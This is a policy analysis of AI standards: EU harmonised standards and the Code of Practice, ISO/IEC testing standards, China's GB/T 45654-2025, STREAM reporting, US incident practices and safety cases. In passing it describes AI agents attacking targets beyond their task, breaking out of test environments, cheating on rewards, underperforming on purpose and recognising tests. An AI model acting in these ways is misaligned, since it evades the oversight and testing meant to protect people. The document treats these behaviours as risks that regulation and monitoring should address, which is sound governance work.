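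The Commission does not automatically accept existing international standards. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, could be used to meet the Act's quality management duty. It decided that the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's, and asked for a new standard.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The published explanation can be very short. When the European Commission (2024) cited EN ISO 13408-1:2024, a revised standard for medical products, it mentioned an assessment carried out with CEN and CENELEC, then concluded in one sentence that the standard satisfied the requirements it aimed to cover. A company or court would learn little from that sentence about why a particular clause is good enough.

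The presumption of conformity starts when a standard is cited. Public authorities must then disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. In the cyber example, suppose a cited standard allows release after a single laboratory result below 60%. The developer gets 52%, and the authority's laboratory gets 66%. The authority would have to prove that the model breaks the law even though the developer did the test correctly, and a gap of that size can arise by chance. Without the standard, the developer would have had to explain why anyone should trust its 52%.

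A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection to the standard itself, after which the Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the standard's citation. This is a slow remedy for a model that is already on sale.

### Delays and the first cited standard

JTC 21 missed its first deadline by more than a year. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, CEN and CENELEC were originally due to adopt the standards by April 2025. A new request in the second quarter of 2025 moved the date to August 2026, when the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. Even if the committee had met this deadline, the Commission would have had no time to assess the standards and companies no time to apply them. The presentation attributes the delay to technical complexity, the time needed for consensus and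 the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up standards development, which are set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry had a positive outcome, the formal vote would be skipped, and any comments from the enquiry could be addressed only in the next version of the standard.

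Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates among the committee's hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC answer that the measures are temporary, that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication.

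Postponing the comments seems the riskiest part of the package. An expert might find a mistake during the enquiry, and the standard might be published with the mistake still in it. If the Commission missed the mistake and cited the standard, companies would be presumed to comply with the law for following a clause that the committee already knew was wrong. The corrected version would then need its own assessment and citation before it had the same effect.

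One standard, EN 18286, has now completed the whole process. It specifies a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

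EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that follows the standard can claim the presumption of conformity for that system, but not for the accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity of its product. Other standards in the series cover those topics. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the series by the fourth quarter of 2026, but no second AI standard appears to have reached the Official Journal by late November.

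EU lawmakers responded to the delays by postponing the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement (previously 2 August 2026).
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027).

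The regulation cites the late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the change. An earlier proposal would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final text has fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if JTC 21 is late again.

Some manufacturers would still have to pay for an outside assessor if standards were missing. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's technical requirements on high-risk systems. EN 18286 doesn't count towards these because it covers quality management, which is in a different section of the Act. Without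 the rest of the series or the substitutes, the manufacturer couldn't assess its own product.

### No harmonised standard for general-purpose models

None of these standards is specifically for frontier models. The AI Act separates high-risk systems, which it defines mostly by their use, from general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses. If a company uses a frontier model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is a high-risk system and the company can use EN 18286. But the standard does not help the model's developer show that it has assessed the risk of cyberattacks.

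Article 40 of the Act allows harmonised standards for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. But the 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission describes the current work as having the same scope. The Commission does not seem to have made a separate request for general-purpose models since then. The Omnibus obliges it to request more standards without undue delay, but only to help companies comply with the high-risk duties and product safety laws together.

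Until a harmonised standard exists, developers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary EU Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Omnibus makes clear that following such a code does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

A harmonised standard for frontier models would probably take years. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request in May 2023 to its citation in October 2026, and it covers management, a subject committees have written standards on for decades. If the Commission sent a request for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process took as long, the citation would come in June 2030.

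### Objections to private standards in public law

The most basic objection is that private organisations end up writing law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, relies on the 2016 James Elliott Construction case. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because its citation has legal effects. The group concludes that standards should be drafted as openly and accountably as other laws.

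The Commission replies that a standard has no legal effect until a public authority has assessed and cited it. Since the 2016 ruling, the Commission has also published guidance for its officials on these checks and become more involved in drafting standards. It can reject a standard but not rewrite it, and it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements.

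This reply is fairly convincing for a standard on how to keep logs, but weaker for one that decides how much risk is acceptable, because experts in logging or statistics have no special authority on that question. Rejecting a standard is also difficult when companies are waiting for it. The Act does let the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

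A related complaint is that large companies dominate the committee. The Commission points to a survey begun in March 2025, which found that more than half of the experts in JTC 21 were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. ANEC, a consumer organisation, helped to write the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU also pays for some of this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

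The survey is inconclusive because outsiders can't check it. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with industry clients, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. The number of members is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay people to attend every meeting.

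The campaigners want rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such rules would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to exclude them, but they could still be required to disclose whom they work for. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct currently protects participants' identities and affiliations. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called on the Commission to act.

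People also object to paying to read the law. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. An AI company can easily afford this, but the price is an obstacle for a journalist or job applicant who wants to know what a company had to do. Standards bodies depend on such sales to fund their work, so free access would require other funding.

Courts have moved towards free access. In a 2024 case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for non-commercial purposes once the government had incorporated them into law.

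The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which should now include EN 18286. It argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because these have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry but has no right to see the earlier discussions in which the committee chose between stricter and looser wording.

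## The technical standards available for frontier AI

As of late 2026, no available standard appears to both name a test for severe risks from frontier models and set a score at which a model fails. The international ISO and IEC standards cover how a company manages AI and plans its tests. The EU Code of Practice covers severe risks in detail but lets developers set the limits. A Chinese standard sets numerical pass rates, mostly for tests of whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. Two narrower documents cover how developers report biological tests and how they handle AI agents that break the rules.

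### Management and risk standards

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, wrote it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records, audits and reviews through which a company controls its work. Outside auditors can certify a company against it.

The company must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and consider the effects on people and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. Control A.6.2.4 requires the company to define and document verification and validation measures for an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them.

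A developer could meet that clause with almost any test result. Suppose its written policy is to run the invented cyber suite before each release and have its head of research review any score above 90%. A model scores 85%, and the company releases it. The auditor can check that the policy exists, the test took place and the company kept the result. The auditor might also question a criterion that plainly doesn't suit a risk the company has identified. But the standard sets no limit that 85% would exceed.

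ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that must suit both a bank that buys a chatbot and a company that trains frontier models, so it would be the wrong place for a fixed limit on a model's hacking skill. Anthropic announced its certification under the standard in January 2025. The certificate is some evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but almost no evidence of how dangerous its models are. EN 18286, the EU's first harmonised AI standard, has the same limitation because it also covers management.

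ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000. It contains recommendations but no requirements, so a company can't be certified against it. Each organisation chooses its own risk criteria, so one developer could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and another only 1 in a million, and both could be following the guidance.

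ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists two newer documents among the committee's achievements. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessments of an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates more consistent, but it doesn't change the requirements a model must meet.

### The ISO/IEC series on testing AI

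The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing directly. SC 42 is developing it in parts, of which one is definitely out.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Possibly published |
| 7 | Red teaming | In preparation in April 2026 |
| 8 | Quality assessment of generative AI that turns text prompts into text | Working group's draft in June 2026 |

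Part 2 is a Technical Specification, not a full international standard. It gives requirements and guidance for applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers choose their methods based on the risks of the particular system. SC 42 prepared the text with the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering, according to the ISO (2025) draft. SGS, a certification company, predicts in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) that the series will become a "cornerstone" for trustworthy AI.

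Part 2 could help a laboratory plan and record its tests for the cyber limit so that another laboratory can follow them. The task suite, the harness and the 60% threshold would have to come from another source.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reports that part 3 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), simulation and evaluation frameworks, and cites MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons describes part 8 as still "emerging".

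Parts 7 and 8 are the most relevant to frontier models because they cover red teaming and generative AI. ISO's planned scope for part 7 includes identifying risks and ways of attacking a system, then planning and carrying out the assessment. Singapore proposed part 8, and SC 42 considered it at a meeting of more than 250 experts there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

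According to ISO's summary, Part 8 will treat safety as an aspect of quality and explain how to interpret and document results. However, its title limits it to systems that take text and return text. An agent that spends a day running commands in a simulated hospital network seems to fall outside that scope, or at best on its edge. So even when finished, Part 8 may be of little use for the tests that a cyber limit would mainly depend on.

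### What the EU Code demands of model evaluations

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest document on severe risks from frontier models. It came out in July 2025 and applies to what the AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

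They must run model evaluations for each risk before placing a model on the market, and these must include open-ended testing for abilities nobody expected. An appendix specifies the conditions:

- Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario could, and minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.
- The test set-up must match how people will use the model, including equivalent tools and supporting software.
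- Test teams need suitable expertise, for example a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field.
- They need enough computing power to repeat runs and, as appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

These conditions deal with several faults in current testing. The second would probably have ruled out the harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, if the test had concerned a systemic risk. The last, which gives 20 days as an example, allows far more time than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra, though the 20 days also cover designing and analysing the test.

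The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by having the test independently repeated or by giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enough material about it, so a test could qualify without a second laboratory running it. The Code sets no figure for how closely results must agree, so the 15-point differences in the invented trial would not automatically disqualify the cyber suite.

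The most important gap is that developers set their own thresholds. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also decides how to use those tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if the risk meets its criteria. It must add a safety margin for weak elicitation and other uncertainties, but the Code doesn't specify how large. One company could treat a score of 60% on a suite of cyber tests as the start of a dangerous tier, and another could choose 80%.

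METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such tiers might look like. Its cyber tier begins when a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe this tier and that the protections it suggests may not be enough.

For biology, METR proposes a comparison with earlier models instead of a number. It would presume that a model is in the dangerous tier if it does as well on indirect tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all taken extra precautions. Later evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, could overturn the presumption. A developer might now cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, but it would be weak evidence because it was too small to rule out a large benefit. METR's draft doesn't specify how strong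 the new evidence would have to be.

### "State of the art"

The Code requires evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimates to be at least "state of the art". Its glossary defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is what developers of the models it covers accept as the best method at the time. The recitals allow less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a developer might not need elaborate tests for a model that can't complete even the simplest steps of an attack.

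This wording works well when tests go out of date, because the duty changes as soon as a better method appears, without a committee vote.

The disadvantage is that nobody can look up what the duty currently requires. In 2026 OpenAI reported that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A test without those settings probably no longer counts as state of the art for a similar agent, but it's hard to say whether it did a month before that report. Under the Commission's checklist, the text of harmonised standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the phrase "state of the art" would have trouble meeting that criterion.

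A developer that relies on a particular method must keep a justification for the AI Office. The office can examine this justification, but it would still need its own experts to judge whether a better method existed at the time.

### Alternative means and similarly safe models

The Code allows for methods that its drafters did not foresee. Under one recital, if developers can demonstrate equal or better safety by alternative, more efficient means, those means should count as advancing the state of the art and be considered for wider use.

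A recital helps readers interpret a text but creates no exemption. A developer can cite it to argue that a new kind of evaluation is good enough, but not to skip evaluation. The developer would also have to show that the new method provides equal safety, which is difficult because the field has no agreed measure of safety for comparing it with the method it would replace.

The operative text is more flexible about security, where a developer may replace many of the listed protections if the alternative achieves the same objective. For example, the Code lists a policy on removable media as a way to keep out malicious software. A company whose computers have no ports for such media could presumably argue that it had met the objective, and an inspector could check that claim by looking at the computers.

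A separate rule for "similarly safe or safer models" lets a developer avoid some duties, including outside evaluation, if a new model compares well with an older reference model whose risks seem acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

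That last condition is the closest thing in the Code to a pass mark, and the margin matters. If a new model is exactly as capable as the old one and the developer runs five benchmarks, the new model has about an even chance of scoring higher on each by luck. Without a margin, it would therefore meet the condition only about 3% of the time. But a generous margin would let capabilities rise gradually, because a model that has completed the full risk assessment can become the reference for the next. Five releases that each scored 3 points higher than the last would raise the score by 15 points in total.

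The Code tells developers to allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which should limit the creep. It doesn't give a number for either margin.

### The legal effect of the Code

Developers can use the voluntary Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It also creates no presumption of conformity. If a developer follows the Code and measures a score of 52% on the cyber suite, but the AI Office's testers measure 66%, the developer can point to its careful procedure. The AI Office may still find a breach, without first having to rebut a presumption of conformity.

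A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same duties under the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that breach the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount.

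Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that address the same topics as the Code. A finished ISO/IEC standard on red teaming could therefore help them without any change to the law.

### China's question banks and pass rates

GB/T 45654-2025 is a Chinese national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, was responsible for it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it isn't compulsory by itself. But it supports rules that require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has good reason to meet it.

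The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It sets a pass rate for each test and minimum sizes for the question banks and samples.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
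| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

A developer also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

A model that refused everything would pass the second test in the table but fail the third, so a developer can't get a good safety result by making its product useless. The samples are large enough to keep chance variation small. A model that answers 88% of similar questions acceptably in the long run would reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 only about 3% of the time.

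Marking is harder to keep consistent, because people have to decide what is acceptable. The pass rates are also less comparable than they look, since each company builds its own question bank. A company that scores 95% may have a safer model than one that scores 91%, or it may have used easier questions.

The tests mainly measure content. The first of the five groups of risks covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy is critical. None of the groups covers whether a model can break into a network, help a novice produce a virus or escape its operator's control.

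The refusal tests don't fill this gap, because they measure how the model responds when asked. A model capable of explaining how to build a weapon can pass by refusing to, and an attacker may later find a prompt that gets round the refusal. The pass rates would also be far too lenient for severe risks. Under the 90% rule, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but even one complete answer on producing a dangerous virus could be too many.

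China's standard shows that a committee can write the number of test questions and the required pass rates into a national standard for language models. A committee on severe risks would have a harder task, because a high score on a virology test, for example, is only indirect evidence of possible harm, whereas the content China's standard forbids is itself what the authorities want to prevent.

### Reporting biological and chemical tests

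STREAM standardises how developers report on a test but leaves the test itself to them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They work at organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological skills. No law requires developers to use it.

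A report that follows STREAM states which threat the test relates to and what result would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability. It gives the number of questions, an example question, the scoring method and any comparison with human experts. It identifies the exact model version and the safeguards that were active, and states how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's skills, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. It also describes any notable disagreement about what the results mean and states how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before release.

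Such details matter because developers sometimes change a published test. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not compare the scores with earlier ones unless they knew exactly what had changed.

If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Vishwarupe and colleagues later proposed a similar confidential review for research papers.

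McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or the soundness of the conclusions. For example, a reader couldn't tell from even a complete report on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge whether the test's threshold is sensible.

STREAM's reporting criteria include the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, but not results from a second laboratory. A developer's repeat runs can't reveal differences between laboratories, so a regulator that treated the developer's uncertainty figure as the full uncertainty would set its safety margin too small.

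### American practices for incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for incidents in which an agent misbehaves during training or testing. It comes from three US agencies, namely NIST (through CAISSI), the National Security Agency (through its AI security centre) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The title uses "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

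The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Under these practices, developers should build technical controls, prepare their staff, watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitoring works. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, shut down the unwanted activity and confirm that containment holds before the agents resume work. They should also coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

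NIST, NSA and CISA define an incident as significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit rules or controls. Actions that an attacker tells the agent to take don't count, so the definition excludes ordinary misuse. Deciding what is "significant" or "implicit" takes a good deal of judgement. In the British institute's test, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task when the rules didn't mention the internet. Those runs would count as incidents only if the task implied a limit and an attack in a simulation is considered significant.

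None of the ten practices is a test with a pass mark. They do not specify how many incidents the monitors must catch or how quickly staff must stop an agent. Such numbers would be easier to agree on than a limit on hacking skill, because a company can simulate an incident and time the response.

More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists areas for future work, including an update to SP 800-61, the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, and new resources to help model developers prepare.

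### The documents compared

| Document | Who wrote it | What it requires | Test with a pass mark? | Severe risks from frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | A management system for AI | No | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | SC 42 | Nothing; it gives guidance on managing risks | No | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | SC 42 and the software engineering committee | Choosing and applying software tests according to risk | No | Not specifically |
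| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Independent experts, in a process under the AI Act | State-of-the-art evaluations, risk tiers, safeguards and reports | No; developers set their own tiers | Yes |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese committee TC260 | Limits on training data, and tests of answers and refusals | Yes | No, mainly content |
| STREAM | Researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere | Detailed reports on benchmark tests | No | Yes, chemical and biological |
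| US incident practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | Nothing binding; it recommends ten practices | No | Yes, agents that escape their operator's control |

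## Giving documented reasons for each requirement

The EU Code of Practice lets each developer decide where its danger tiers begin, so outsiders have to look at the reasons for a threshold to judge whether it is sensible. Developers seldom publish those reasons in full. Written reasons help readers distinguish what the evidence supports from what somebody had to decide, though they can't make a weak test stronger.

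A full justification covers the harm, the path by which a model could cause it, how the requirement makes the harm less likely, why the committee chose the threshold, the evidence and its uncertainty, the alternatives the committee rejected, and the events that should trigger a review.

### A record for the 60% cyber limit

The table below adds the reason that was missing from the invented cyber requirement. The path entry is loosely based on a threat scenario that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces from Meta's framework. In that scenario, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network and carries out the whole attack for much less than criminals charge for the same service. The other entries are invented.

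| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack shuts down a hospital's computers and delays urgent treatment | Evidence that criminals have done this; judgement that it is serious enough for a rule |
| Path | A customer with no hacking skills has the model enter the network, gain wider access, move between computers and lock the patient records | Evidence from past attacks for each step; judgement that an unskilled person could get a model through all of them |
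| Effect of the requirement | The safeguards block most such requests from the first day of sale | Evidence from attempts to get round the safeguards; judgement about how many attackers would switch to another model |
| Threshold | In a simulated hospital network, four earlier models that scored up to 55% never finished the attack, and two that scored 65% or more sometimes did | Evidence for a line between 55% and 65%; judgement for 60% |
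| Evidence and uncertainty | One trial in five laboratories, with a reproducibility standard deviation of about 5.5 points; no study with human attackers | Evidence |
| Alternatives rejected | A limit on training computation, which is only loosely tied to hacking skill; safeguards on every model, which would burden harmless ones | Mostly judgement about costs |
| Review | A model below 60% helps in a real attack, or a better harness raises a reference model's score by 10 points | Judgement |

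Only one of the seven entries rests entirely on evidence. The threshold entry also shows a problem with the requirement, because the 60% is the midpoint between the harmless models and the dangerous ones. That choice would make sense if the committee thought both mistakes were equally bad.

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model cost $20 million, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $500 million of harm on average. If the safeguards prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 20/500, or 4%. If they prevent only half of it, the threshold is 8%. Either way, the score limit should probably be nearer 55% than 60%, although six models are far too few to show at what score the chance reaches 4%.

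The record lets a developer that dislikes this conclusion dispute the $500 million or ask for more models in the simulation, rather than only complain about the 60%. A similar record for biology would have a larger gap in its threshold entry, because the laboratory trial with novices mostly covered one generation of models.

### Leaking current and airbags

For decades, medical device standards have given reasons for their requirements. IEC 60601-1, on electrical safety, has an annex that gives guidance and rationale for clauses marked with an asterisk. The annex is informative, so it adds nothing to what the clauses require of a manufacturer.

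One entry in the annex covers current that leaks through a part touching the patient's heart. The limit is 10 microamperes in normal use and 50 if one protection has failed. According to the annex, the chance of a dangerous heart rhythm is about 0.2% at 10 microamperes and about 1% at 50. It also notes that a catheter can trigger the same rhythm by touch, without any current, and that manufacturers can readily meet the lower limit. A committee that wants to change the limit can therefore see that it rests partly on physiology and partly on what engineers can build.

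In the United States, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency that adopts a rule after public comment to explain it in a concise general statement of its "basis and purpose". Another section lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a later version of Standard 208, the car safety rule that the Sixth Circuit had partly struck down because of its crash-test dummy.

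In 1977 the US government again ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the requirement. NHTSA said it doubted that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars and people could permanently detach most of these belts.

The Supreme Court ruled that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain the "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do so. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have required airbags, but its explanation didn't discuss that option. Five justices also rejected its reasoning on the belts. The other four thought a new administration could reasonably reassess the costs and benefits, as long as it stayed within the law.

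The outcome of this case depended on a rejected alternative, so explaining why alternatives were rejected can be an essential part of a justification. The Court also applied the duty to give reasons to an agency that was removing a safety rule, which matters for AI because companies have weakened some of their commitments. But the Act binds federal agencies, and a standards committee or an AI developer has no such duty unless another law creates one.

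### Tracing a claim to a test

The record for the 60% limit explains a rule that applies to every model, whereas a safety case argues that one particular system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. In Britain they spread to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry recommended requiring each operator to explain to the regulator why its platform was safe.

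A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. Suppose a developer claims that it can release a model without extra safeguards because the model won't help anyone to attack a hospital. The model scored 48% on the cyber suite. The argument from that score to the claim has three steps:

1. The model's true score is below 60%, because 48% is low enough to allow for differences between laboratories.
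2. A model with a true score below 60% can't carry out the hospital attack, because no such model did so in the simulation.
3. Customers can't close the gap with better tools or their own skill, because a team of professional hackers tried for a month and failed.

Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of the first step, 80% sure of the second if the first is true, and 90% sure of the third if both are true. The argument then supports the claim with about 68% confidence (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). Running the suite in more laboratories might raise the first figure to 99%, but the total only to 71%. If better simulations raised the second figure to 90%, the total would rise to 77%. A developer free to choose would probably rerun the suite, because that is easier.

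This argument, that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm, is called an inability argument. A model that scored 75% would need a control argument, which is that safeguards prevent the harm even though the model has the skill. The evidence would come from attacks on the safeguards. The third common type is an alignment argument, which is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. It would be of limited use here because the attacker is a person, but it matters more for training runs in which an agent might break out of its test environment.

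OpenAI had several such incidents in 2026. That September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

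The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main contents of the guidelines. Developers would attack their own test environments to find gaps, store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and avoid rewarding models that cheat. A live monitor would alert staff and pause a run automatically. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and block the run if this reaches a set level. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

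Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. That seems fair, though a safety case needs more than a list of safeguards. The developer must also argue that the safeguards are sufficient together, and explain why a run should stop when a model recognises, for example, 20% of its tests rather than 10%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced a safety case process and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

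### How far companies explain their thresholds

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The companies often left the reasons for their thresholds implicit. They rarely explained how uncertainty had affected a threshold, or how a capability translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It was also unclear whether similar tiers in different domains, such as biology and automated AI research, represent the same level of risk.

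Anthropic was among the most explicit about its reasons. It said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. This explains why there are several levels with increasingly strict precautions, but not why any level begins where it does.

Ziosi and colleagues contrast these thresholds with the limit in aviation, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. European guidance on that rule explains where the number comes from. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divides the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for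 each.

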